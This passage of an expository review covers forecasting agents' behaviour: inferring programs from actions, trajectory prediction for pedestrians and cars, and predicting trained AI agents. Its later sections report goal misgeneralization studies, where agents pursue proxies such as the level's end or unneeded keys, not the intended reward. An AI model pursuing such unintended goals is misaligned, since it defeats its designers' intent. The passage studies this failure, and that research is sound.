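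ROTE has the same problem with the shopper, who turned right, towards the grocer, on four days out of five. "Turn right" and "go to the grocer" each match four of the five turns, so their likelihoods are equal and only their priors distinguish them. Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the language model gives "go to the grocer" three times the prior probability of "turn right". After the shops swap sides, the forecast probability of a right turn is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the priors are reversed, it is 0.65. Like the tally of shops, neither program uses distance, so neither would predict the effect of the roadworks.

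### Chores in a simulated household

Jha and colleagues also tested ROTE on Partnr, a household simulator in which agents controlled by language models do chores such as finding a plate and cleaning it. The agents can see only part of the house, and nobody wrote their routines by hand. The task was to predict which of 19 tools, such as "explore" or "pick", an agent would use in its last step before finishing. The prediction did not have to include the object or place.

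ROTE's best score was 53.7%, compared with 33.3% for direct prompting and 5.0% for AutoToM. Guessing would score 5.3%. ROTE also beat a language model fine-tuned to imitate the agents. These results are better evidence for programs than the gridworld scores, because these agents were not state machines. Still, a program can correctly predict which tool an agent will use without capturing the chore the agent is doing. For example, one program ROTE inferred explores whenever it can, otherwise picks something up, otherwise puts something down, and otherwise waits.

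In Jha and colleagues' tests, accuracy with DeepSeek-Coder fell from 53.7% to 44.0% when the language model had to write a strict state machine. The evidence that strict structure hurts is mixed, because with Llama the strict version scored higher than the looser one (51.0% against 43.9%), though with standard errors of about 7 points. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may work better for goal-directed agents in a partly hidden world.

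### Recovering longer programs

The language models in these tests were small even for 2025. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) gave a related task to twelve much stronger ones. The targets are 75 programs, 29 to 443 lines long, for five games including poker and a snake game. A language model watches the hidden program play 20 opponents, writes a program to match it, and revises that program over five rounds. It can also write its own opponents to provoke informative behaviour.

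The score is the average distance between the two programs' actions in games the learner has not seen, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Each learner starts with a simple program, and the twelve models reduced that program's distance from the target by 34% to 72%. Rahmani and colleagues also tried a version modelled on ROTE, in which the language model writes five programs after one round of observation and Bayesian scoring selects among them. With GPT-5, the average distance was 0.23 for this version, 0.16 for repeated revision and 0.15 for revision with specially written opponents.

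This was not a replication of ROTE, which writes 30 programs and replaces bad ones. The revising learner also saw five rounds of games instead of one, so revision alone may not explain the gap. Even so, letting a language model inspect its wrong predictions and repair the program is a plausible improvement. The test games had the same rules and pool of opponents as the observed games, so the results do not show how the recovered programs would perform in a changed game.

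### How people recognise a routine

A forecaster who can use either a goal model or a program has to judge which suits the agent. People seem to make a similar judgement about each other. Ullman and Bass's *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People* (2024) gives the example of a barista who asks whether a customer wants milk. The customer doesn't usually wonder what the barista believes or wants, because the question is part of a script.

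Researchers asked 2,962 adults in the United States how many of their interactions in the past week had involved someone acting automatically. The average answer was 44.5%, but responses clustered around 30% and 70%. In a second study, people watched short video clips and rated how automatic, informative, engaging, convincing or likeable the speaker seemed. Each person rated only one of these qualities. Ratings of automaticity took about six seconds each and were very consistent. When the researchers randomly split the raters into halves, the halves' average ratings of the 90 clips correlated at 0.94.

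The raters could agree and still be wrong. Ullman and Bass stress that they measured impressions, not whether anyone was following a script. People may also miss routines when they have to predict an action, as most did with Gershman and colleagues' commuter.

One objection is that a barista with a script still has a goal, such as doing the job well. Ullman and Bass reply that we don't need this extra mental state to explain how the customer understands the question. Including it helps a forecaster when something changes. If the café runs out of milk, a barista thinking about the customer's order will stop offering it, while one reciting a script may offer it again.

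Some cues could help a forecaster set the prior probability that an agent is following a routine. *Teaching Without Thinking* (Bass, Espinoza and colleagues, 2024) studied how people recognise teachers who are going through the motions. According to Ullman and Bass, that work identified repetition, attention and a lack of hesitation in speech as possible cues. None of these cues is conclusive, since an actor can also rehearse hesitations.

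People also care about the program behind an action when they can see it. In *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, Bigelow and Ullman (2025) taught participants a simple programming language and showed them pairs of maze-solving robots with their code. When two robots behaved identically in the maze shown, participants chose the program that would solve more mazes as "better" 62% of the time. The participants read the code, so the study does not show that people infer programs from behaviour.

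The study is also relevant to ROTE's preference for short programs. When two programs differed only in length, people chose the shorter one as better 89% of the time in the first experiment and 66% in the second. But when Bigelow and Ullman asked which program would solve more mazes, people chose the shorter one only 44% of the time, although both solved about the same number. In ROTE's tests, however, shorter programs were associated with more accurate predictions.

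## Pedestrians and drivers in unfamiliar scenes

A delivery robot or self-driving car often has to predict how pedestrians and drivers will move on a street it has no recordings of. Researchers have encoded general knowledge about this movement in cost functions that a planner can use on any map, in neural networks trained on recorded movement, and in the simple rule that people will keep moving as they are.

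### Measuring the error

The average and final errors reported for the endpoint networks are short for the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE). For a single forecast $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_n$ of the true positions $p_1, \dots, p_n$, they are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat p_n - p_n \rVert.$$

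Suppose a woman is walking east at one metre per second, and a four-second forecast has her continuing at the same speed and in the same direction. After two seconds she turns north. The forecast is right after one and two seconds, 1.41 metres out after three and 2.83 metres out after four. The average error is 1.06 metres and the final error is 2.83 metres. If the forecast had stopped at two seconds, both errors would have been zero, so these figures mean little without the length of the forecast. Mistakes about timing also increase both errors. If she had walked straight on at half the speed, the predicted route would have been right but the final error would still have been 2 metres.

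An unfamiliar scene may be another street in the same set of recordings, a city the training data did not cover, or a known road whose layout researchers have changed. The people are usually new too, so these tests don't show whether a forecaster can predict a known person after her route changes.

### Learning what terrain costs

In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (2009), Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues assume that people move efficiently towards a destination, and learn from recorded paths how strongly people avoid different kinds of feature in their surroundings. Because these preferences are tied to kinds of feature rather than particular places, a planner can use them after something in the room has moved, or in a different building.

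Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012), in *Activity Forecasting*, applied this to outdoor video. A program first labels the ground and the things on it with nine categories, such as grass, kerb, building and car. The reward for standing in a square $s$ is a weighted sum of 40 features, including how likely the square is to be grass and how close it is to a building:

$$r(s) = \theta \cdot f(s).$$

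As in Deo and Trivedi's model, a path's probability rises exponentially with its total reward. This rule comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues' *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. To find the weights $\theta$, the program compares the features along real paths with those along the paths its planner produces. If real walkers spend more of their trip on the footpath than the planner's walkers do, the program raises the reward for the footpath and plans again.

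With invented numbers, suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.3 on a car park and 0.2 on a footpath. Crossing the car park takes 30 steps, for a total penalty of 9.0, while the footpath takes 42 steps, for a total of 8.4. If these are the only routes, the footpath has a probability of 0.65. On another site, the car park crossing is the same but the footpath takes 60 steps, so its total penalty rises to 12 and its probability falls to 0.05. The weights are the same on both sites, and the planner calculates the new probability from the map.

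Kitani and colleagues used 92 videos from two scenes, in which people walked to a car, away from one, or straight through. They gave the planner each person's destination and measured the log loss per step. The last column converts that loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the step the person took.

| Predictor | Log loss | Probability of the true step |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with learned costs | 1.594 | 0.20 |
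| One-step model using nearby terrain | 1.935 | 0.14 |
| Tally of earlier moves in each square | 2.152 | 0.12 |
| Random walk | 2.197 | 0.11 |

The planner was better for every activity in both scenes, but it was also given the destination. The formulas for the one-step model and the tally don't include a destination, so part of the gap comes from knowing where someone is going. In a separate test, Kitani and colleagues had the planner infer the destination from how much progress the observed steps made towards each possible one. For most activities, its forecasts improved little after about 30% of the path had been observed.

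The transfer test is more relevant to unfamiliar scenes. It measures the distance in pixels between real and forecast paths, with some allowance for timing. On the first scene, the error was 9.9 with costs learned there and 10.4 with costs learned on the second. On the second scene, the error was 9.0 with costs learned there and 7.5 with costs learned on the first. Kitani and colleagues attribute the lower error to the first scene's larger number of training paths.

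The learned costs therefore worked as well, or nearly as well, in the new scene as in the original. We would expect this if the argument for goal models is right, but two scenes from one dataset are a small sample, and Kitani and colleagues did not report how the direct models performed in the new scene. The tally could not have been used there because its counts belong to particular squares, but the one-step model could have been tested, since its inputs are terrain features. Its score would have shown how much of the transfer came from planning and how much from describing the ground in general terms.

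A model can use ground labels in a new scene without a planner. Ballan and colleagues (2016) match parts of a new scene to similar parts of the training scenes, then predict that people will move as they did in training, including the routes they typically chose. This is a direct model with a good description of the situation, like the tally of shops. It should work where a new crossing resembles an old one, but it has less relevant data where a familiar-looking footpath leads to a locked gate.

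### Inferring where a car is going

Roads suit inverse planning because a driver has few places to go. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) describes IGP2, a system that lists the possible goals of each nearby car, mainly the visible ends of the roads ahead. It assumes that drivers combine a few manoeuvres, such as following a lane, changing lane, turning, giving way and stopping.

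For each goal $g$, IGP2 makes two plans. One is the best route from where it first saw the car, with reward $\hat r_g$. The other follows what the car has actually done and then continues as well as possible, with reward $\bar r_g$. The rewards depend on driving time, smoothness, the curvature of the path and the distance to the car in front. The likelihood of the observed driving is

$$L(\text{driving} \mid g) = \exp\left(\beta(\bar r_g - \hat r_g)\right), \qquad \beta = 1.$$

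If a driver's actions would lose a lot of reward on the way to a given goal, she probably has a different goal. Suppose a car stops before a junction. Stopping loses 4 points of reward if the driver wants to go straight on or turn left, but only 0.5 if she wants to turn right across oncoming traffic and has to wait anyway. With equal priors, the probability of a right turn rises from 0.33 to 0.94. IGP2 can then predict that she will wait until the oncoming car has passed, which leaves a gap for the self-driving car to use.

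Albrecht and colleagues ran 100 variations of each of four simulated situations and measured how many seconds the self-driving car needed.

| Forecast of the other cars | Lane change | Junction | Roundabout | Merging at a queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGP2, all goals | 5.97 | 7.24 | 8.54 | 10.83 |
| IGP2, most probable goal only | 5.99 | 7.23 | 8.36 | 10.40 |
| Same lane, same speed | 6.04 | 9.80 | 10.49 | 12.83 |
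| Same, but always gives way | 6.01 | 12.89 | 10.90 | 16.78 |

Inferring goals saved about two seconds in three of the four situations. It saved no time in the first situation because every version changed lane to avoid a slowing car.

Acting on only the most probable goal was slightly faster still. Albrecht and colleagues also modified the last two situations so that the other car slowed down as if to leave the roundabout or let someone in, but then accelerated and went straight on. The version that acted on one goal collided in 2% to 3% of these runs, while the version that considered all the goals had no collisions. This is a practical reason to average over goals, as the posterior predictive does.

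IGP2 has no special difficulty with a new road layout, because it gets the exits from the map and plans from there. It completed all 20 routes through two randomly laid-out towns. It still identified the right goal when the researchers hid a car's entire lane change from it.

But these tests leave out most of what makes real drivers hard to predict. The simulated drivers chose from the same list of manoeuvres that IGP2 uses to interpret them, and a simulated detector supplied each car's current manoeuvre, giving the correct one a probability of 0.9. Albrecht and colleagues compared IGP2 with a baseline that assumed constant speed, not with a trained network. As in Swamy and colleagues' merging experiment, they measured the self-driving car's performance rather than the accuracy of the forecasts.

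*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022) describes two later systems from the same line of work. GOFI infers goals and also whether there are objects the self-driving car can't see. GRIT, which recognises goals with decision trees, was tested on recorded traffic from four urban scenarios in two datasets.

### The straight-line rule

Outperforming straight-line extrapolation is a minimum test of whether a predictor understands where people are going. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared neural networks with a rule that assumes each pedestrian will keep the speed and direction given by their last two positions. The comparison covered 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes, two from the ETH dataset and three from UCY. The networks were trained on four scenes and tested on the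 fifth. They used 3.2 seconds of walking to predict the next 4.8 seconds, in which a person covers about six metres.

The errors below are in metres, averaged over the five scenes except in the last column. The bottom three predictors each made 20 forecasts, and only the closest counted.

| Predictor | Average error | Final error | Average error, Hotel scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
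| RED (recurrent network) | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SR-LSTM (models interactions) | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Linear regression | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| Simple feed-forward network | 0.74 | 1.48 | 1.59 |
| Constant velocity, random angles, best of 20 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Social GAN, best of 20 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| SoPhie, best of 20 | 0.54 | 1.15 | 0.76 |

The straight-line forecast had the lowest average error in both groups. Varying its angle at random to produce many forecasts cut the error from 0.39 to 0.28 metres without adding any information about the walkers, so scores that count only the best of many forecasts can be misleading.

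Nearly all of constant velocity's lead over RED comes from the Hotel scene. Over the other four scenes, its average error is 0.42 metres and RED's is 0.43. Among the predictors that make 20 forecasts, Social GAN beat the fan of straight lines in all three UCY scenes and lost in both ETH scenes. Two of the four training scenes came from UCY when the test scene did, but only one came from ETH when the test scene was from ETH. Social GAN may therefore have done better in places more like its training data, though five scenes are too few to be sure.

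Schöller and colleagues found that predictions failed in the Hotel scene because most people there walk up or down the picture, while in the other scenes most walk across it. Networks that received positions in the picture had learned the usual direction of travel and wrongly applied it to Hotel. The shopper's observer made a similar mistake by counting right turns.

Here too, describing the input differently helped. When the researchers gave the simple network each person's movements instead of positions, its average error in the Hotel scene fell from 1.59 to 0.45 metres. Rotating the training paths at random reduced it to 0.30 metres. After both changes, RED's average error over all five scenes was 0.41 metres, almost as good as predicting a straight line.

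With these changes in place, observing people for longer did not improve the predictions. RED's average error was 0.41 metres when given the full 3.2 seconds of movement and 0.40 metres when given only the latest step. Information about other people did not help either, even when the researchers supplied the true future positions of the 12 nearest neighbours.

The finding about history matters more for goal models than the ranking does. A few seconds of steady walking show a person's heading and speed, and apparently not much else that these networks could use. A person would take the same next step towards any destination straight ahead. But the study doesn't show that destinations are useless for prediction, because it included no planner and most of the networks had no information about the surroundings. SoPhie, which received images of the scene, still did worse than the straight-line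 prediction.

### Redrawing the road

Cars have less freedom of movement than pedestrians, so a map should help more in predicting their paths. In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues tested whether three networks used the maps they were given. All three were trained on Argoverse, a dataset recorded in Pittsburgh and Miami, and predicted the next three seconds of a car's path from the previous two. In the original scenes, they almost never predicted that a car would leave the road.

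The researchers then bent the map, starting five metres ahead of the car. They used single turns, double turns and ripples. In one of their examples, the road swings about 31 degrees over ten metres and then runs straight, so that 25 metres ahead it lies 8 metres to the side of where it used to be. To keep each scene drivable, they slowed the car to the highest speed at which its tyres would grip:

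$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g R},$$

where $R$ is the radius of the tightest part of the bend, $g$ is gravity and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, set to 0.7. For that example the limit is about 34 kilometres per hour.

The table shows the share of scenes with at least one forecast point off the road, and the share of all forecast points that were off the road.

| Predictor | Scenes, original roads | Scenes, altered roads | Points, altered roads |
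|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% | 23% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% | 22% |
| DATF | 2% | 82% | 43% |
| Lane-following rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For each scene and network, a search tried 60 alterations and kept the one that put the largest share of the forecast off the road, so these are not failure rates for ordinary bends. LaneGCN failed on at least one drivable bend in two thirds of scenes. The bends that made LaneGCN fail also made WIMP fail in 61% of cases and DATF in 82%, so they weren't peculiar to one network.

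Bahari and colleagues suggest that this happens because, in most of the training examples, a car's recent path already showed where it would go, so a network could score well while making little use of the map. Bending the road removes that clue. The copycat problem in behaviour cloning has the same cause.

After additional training on altered roads, LaneGCN's predictions left the road in 46% of scenes instead of 66%, and its displacement errors on the original roads did not rise. The researchers also looked for real places that resembled their altered roads, and found some in New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico where the network failed too. These were selected examples, so they don't give a failure rate for any of these places.

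The lane-following rule is a hand-written predictor that keeps to the centre of the lane within the limits of how a car can steer. Because it infers no goal, its perfect score is evidence for building the map into the forecast, not for inferring what the driver wants. A forecast that stays on the road can still be wrong, for example if the driver takes a different exit. Nobody has driven the altered roads, so there is no true path for calculating a displacement error.

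The networks in these last two studies date from 2018 to 2020, and predictors trained on more cities may well do better. Newer designs alone did not remove the problem. In the 2024 tests described earlier, Wayformer and Autobots also predicted off-road paths much more often when the roads were redrawn.

### How far ahead the forecast looks

A pedestrian's current speed and direction predict their path well until they turn. If pedestrians turned corners at random, once every 20 seconds on average, the chance of not turning would be 95% over one second, 79% over the 4.8 seconds in Schöller and colleagues' test, and 22% over half a minute. A straight-line forecast would therefore be good for most people over 4.8 seconds or less, but poor for most over half a minute.

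Cars reach the third case sooner than pedestrians. At ten metres per second, a car covers 30 metres in three seconds, a distance that takes a pedestrian about 23 seconds. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a straight-line forecast for that car is off by 1 metre after one second and 9 metres after three. Comparing the two kinds of traffic by seconds is therefore misleading. The number of bends, junctions and exits a person will reach before the forecast ends is a better guide to how much the map and the destination will matter.

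For a robot that keeps replanning, the first second or two of a prediction may matter most. Some planners still use the constant-velocity rule for this purpose. The planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) predicts that pedestrians walking in a straight line will continue straight ahead at their current speed, and it uses a corresponding formula for people walking in a circle.

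The constant-velocity rule predicts whole journeys badly. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) describes a model that learns the points where people tend to change direction and predicts which one a person will go to next. Its predictions included the person's final location 95% of the time, compared with 39% for constant velocity. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because it could predict several final locations while constant velocity gave only one. The model also learned its turning points from other people's recorded paths, so the test shows that constant velocity fails over whole journeys but doesn't show that the model would work somewhere new.

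Tran (2021) argues in *Goal Driven Long Term Trajectory Prediction* that long forecasts are difficult because errors build up, and that a stable forecast needs some account of the walker's destination. Mangalam and colleagues' 30-second forecasts fit this view, although their networks also differed in ways other than whether they predicted an endpoint.

Neither result shows that a forecaster needs a planner once it has a destination and a map. In the closest comparison, by Deo and Trivedi, planned routes were at best slightly more accurate than those produced by behaviour cloning. Planning should help most where the usual route is blocked and the map shows the blockage, but ordinary recordings contain few such moments.

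A single model can also combine momentum and destination. *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues, 2009) reports that inverse reinforcement learning substantially outperforms behaviour cloning where it can be used, but becomes hard to compute as the state description grows. For example, a planner that tracks momentum as eight headings and three speeds needs 240,000 states for a floor of 10,000 squares, instead of 10,000.

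Their solution is to plan over positions only and to let a cloned term handle the rest. The probability of an action $a$, given what the predictor observes, $o$, is

$$P(a \mid o) \propto \exp\left(-E(o,a) - Q(o,a)\right),$$

where $E$ is a learned cost based on immediate features, such as how sharply the person would have to turn, and $Q$ is the planner's cost of taking that action and then going on to the destination. Training sets the weights of both terms together, so the data decide how much each one matters.

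Suppose a man is walking fast along an office corridor and reaches a side passage. The cloned term, which reflects his momentum, gives a penalty of 2 for turning sharply and 0 for going straight. The planner gives a penalty of 9 for reaching his destination through the passage and 12 for reaching it along the corridor. The probability that he turns is 0.12 based on the cloned term alone, 0.95 based on the planner alone, and 0.73 based on both. If someone locks the passage and the planner's map includes the locked door, the planner's penalty for turning rises and the forecast changes to going straight, while the cloned term stays the same. Ratliff and colleagues chose two real problems that can be divided in this way, the turns taxi drivers make and the paths people take through an office.

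## Predicting trained AI agents

The designers of a trained AI agent usually know what they rewarded it for. An observer could treat that reward as the agent's goal and predict its behaviour in a new environment by planning for that goal. But several goals, and some simple habits, can earn the same reward in training, so the intended goal is only one hypothesis. ToMnet avoided this problem by learning from many other agents trained in the same way, which an observer of a single new agent can't do.

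### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels.

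The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and got the same result.

An agent can also hit a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often it would have run into an invisible one. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin may have attracted them slightly. However, *CoinRun* (2023), another replication, suggests that an agent may score higher because it has learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, so a higher score doesn't prove that the coin attracts it.

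Three simple predictors fit the training levels equally well:

| Situation | Wants the coin | Wants the end of the level | Keeps moving right | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training levels | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Ran to the end |
| Coin moved | Goes to the coin | Passes the coin | Passes the coin | Usually passed the coin |
| Agent can walk through the end wall | Depends on where the coin is | Stops at the wall | Goes through | Went through all 114 times |

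Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.8 that the agent wants the coin and 0.2 for the other two hypotheses together. Watching more training levels doesn't change these probabilities. On a level where the coin has moved, suppose the agent would pass it with probability 0.05 if it wanted the coin and 0.9 otherwise. The observer then forecasts that the agent will pass the coin with probability 0.22. If it passes, the probability that it wants the coin falls to 0.18, and if it passes again on a second such level, to 0.01.

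The moved coin is therefore strong evidence against the designers' intended goal, but it can't distinguish between the other two hypotheses. The permeable wall can, because an agent that wanted to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back, and this one never did.

"Keeps moving right" still fits the evidence, but it could describe either a rule or a goal. An agent that valued being as far right as possible would also go through the wall. A level where the only way forward starts by going left would help to distinguish the two, because only a planner should take the detour. The rule also doesn't fully predict the agent's behaviour, since an agent that only pressed "right" would run into the first enemy.

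Behaviour cloning could supply the details of how the agent jumps and dodges. But a clone trained on recordings of the training levels would face the same ambiguity as the agent, because the coin is always at the end of those levels. The clone might make the same mistake as the agent, and so predict it correctly, but the recordings don't guarantee this.

The training method uses two linked networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference to them. In the runs with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates and planned with them would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop there.

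### What the training environments reveal

An observer who knows how the training environments varied can better guess an agent's goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents went for moved coins far more often. In the 2022 replication, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

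A mouse trained to find cheese in a maze needed more variation in its training. When the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. It still favoured the corner after training with the cheese placed anywhere in a small region around it. This tendency faded only when the region was quite large.

Ambiguities can also involve features other than position, such as colour and shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its behaviour in training had not shown which feature it would follow.

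In another game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. "Collect keys" predicts this behaviour better than the reward the designers chose, but an observer would have to think of including it among the candidate goals.

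### A mouse with two destinations

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these maze networks in detail. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, so neither goal alone describes its behaviour.

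The researchers took about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse reaches a square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to predict whether the mouse would get the cheese. It used three features: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the dividing square to the cheese. On mazes not used for fitting, the regression was right 82.4% of the time.

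Always predicting that the agent would go to the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, and the regression made just over a third fewer errors. But the regression, a direct model of behaviour, had a large advantage over the single-goal prediction because it was fitted to data that already included mazes with the cheese in unfamiliar places. The result does not show that a regression fitted to training mazes would have predicted the change.

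A fairer comparison would use a goal model with two destinations. Suppose the corner is worth 10 and the cheese 8, each step reduces a reward's value by 5%, and $\beta$ is 1. If the corner is 20 steps away, the mouse chooses the cheese with probability 0.77 when the cheese is 10 steps away and 0.13 when the cheese is 30 steps away. The mouse's goal seems to change, but its preferences stay the same and only the distance to the cheese differs.

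But this model can't explain everything that Mini and colleagues found. Straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after they controlled for the number of steps. If a planner discounts rewards by walking time, its choice should be the same whether cheese 20 steps away is just behind a wall or on the far side of the maze. The network's choice apparently did depend on this, and the researchers suggest that visual closeness triggers its pursuit of the cheese. A goal model could include this effect only if someone thought to add a term for it.

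The researchers also found evidence of an internal variable that acts partly like a goal. Eleven of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing their activity with activity from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable move at the dividing square in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Changing a single number in one channel often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself had a stronger effect, so these channels are only part of the mechanism.

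### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The measure that MacDermott and colleagues applied to the mouse and the cheese is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better a utility function predicts an agent's actions than a uniform guess does. For each level of success an agent might have, it uses the most random policy that achieves that level, so that it assumes nothing beyond the utility function. In a Markov decision process, these policies follow a form of softmax rationality, and

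$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's real policy, $\pi_\beta$ is the softmax policy for utility function $U$, and $|A|$ is the number of actions. The score is computed with the best $\beta$, so doubling every utility leaves it unchanged.

In the original example, reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The softmax probability of going towards the cheese is $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$, which equals the mouse's actual rate of 0.8 when $\beta$ is $\log 2$, or 0.69. This gives the score of 0.19 reported earlier.

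A uniform guess is a weak baseline because it ignores even the agent's most obvious habits. Suppose another mouse always runs right, and the cheese is on the right in 80% of trials. This mouse also reaches the cheese 80% of the time, so its MEG for cheese is again 0.19. But a direct model that tallies its turns would soon predict every move, with a log loss close to 0, while predictions from the cheese utility function would still have a loss of 0.50.

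If the cheese is now on the right in only 20% of trials, the mouse still runs right. With its old $\beta$, the cheese model has a loss of 1.33, about twice that of a coin toss. Recalculating MEG would give 0.19 again, but with a negative $\beta$, as if the mouse were avoiding cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that an agent can score as highly for minimising a utility function as for maximising it. They leave tests under changed conditions to future work.

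One of their experiments shows that the true reward may not be the most predictive goal even when the environment stays the same. On a small windy grid, they enlarged the destination from one square to four and calculated the best policy each time. MEG for the true reward fell as the destination grew, because more policies would have done well. When they used a neural network to search for the most predictive utility function, MEG stayed high. The best policy always went to the nearest destination squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted it better. That narrower goal would probably predict the agent poorly if it started near a different part of the destination.

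The agent-or-device comparison by Orseau and colleagues uses a stronger baseline than a uniform guess, because its device model learns reactions from the path itself. Langosco and colleagues applied the comparison to scripted paths on a 20-by-20 grid. When the path led to where the goal used to be, the total log loss was 14.1 for the agent model and 30 for the device model. When the path wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the loss was 72 for the agent model and 69 for the device model. The method therefore distinguished an agent with the wrong goal from one that was lost.

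### When the goal is known but the agent's beliefs are not

Even knowing a trained agent's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives the example of a medical AI that always picks whichever of two treatments it expects to produce the better average outcome. Both the AI and the observer know exactly how well each treatment works for its present patients, and the observer also knows how the AI chooses. If the patients then start taking a drug that puts everyone's blood pressure into a particular state, the observer may still be unable to predict which treatment the AI will pick.

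Before the change, 40% of patients were in that state naturally. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. Nobody has seen what would happen to the other 60% if the drug put them in that state. If the AI expects all of these other patients to do well on treatment 0 and badly on treatment 1, it expects overall success rates of 80% for treatment 0 and 40% for treatment 1, so it chooses treatment 0. If it expects the opposite, it expects rates of 20% for treatment 0 and 100% for treatment 1, so it chooses treatment 1. Both sets of beliefs fit everything the AI has done and observed.

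The paper proves when an observer can rule out a choice despite this uncertainty. This is generally easier when the new conditions were already common in the old environment. If 90% of patients had been in that state, with the same success rates, treatment 1 would have worked for at least 90% of all patients and treatment 0 for at most 55%. The observer could then predict treatment 1 without knowing the AI's beliefs about the other patients.

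### Language-model agents

A language-model agent's goal often appears in its prompt, so the observer has an obvious first hypothesis. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this hypothesis in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model. The agent saw a gridworld as text and had to reach a goal square. The researchers compared its moves with an optimal planner's on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15.

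The agent chose optimal moves less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Softmax rationality with a fixed $\beta$ predicts little decline with size, because a wrong step usually wastes two moves on a grid of any size. An observer who estimated $\beta$ on small grids would therefore be overconfident on large ones. Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to the agent's performance. This is evidence against a simple habit such as favouring one direction, although the researchers compared overall scores and did not predict individual moves.

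They also added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the agent always succeeded, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. When there was no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The 75% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because some mistakes would go towards the key by chance. In a third grid, two routes were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up that key in 67.3% of runs, though a planner that values only the stated goal would have no reason to prefer that route. Like the agent trained to open chests, this one seems drawn to keys whether or not it needs them.

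Arghal and colleagues scored the agent against its assigned goal and did not infer one. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, came closer to testing a goal model. They recorded 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b in a single 9-by-9 grid with a key and a door. From these decisions they learned a value for each state, based on the language model's internal activations in that state. Their method predicts each action by applying softmax rationality, with $\beta$ set to 1, to the values of the states that the possible actions lead to. This is a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning that compares only the immediate next states and does not calculate a route. The table shows its accuracy on states left out of the fitting, and the results of a separate experiment on a four-room grid. Random guessing among the four moves would score 25%.

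| Actions to predict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Agent's choice without reasoning | 29.2% |
| Agent's choice after reasoning | 45.2% |
| Four rooms, agent's choice | 45.4% |
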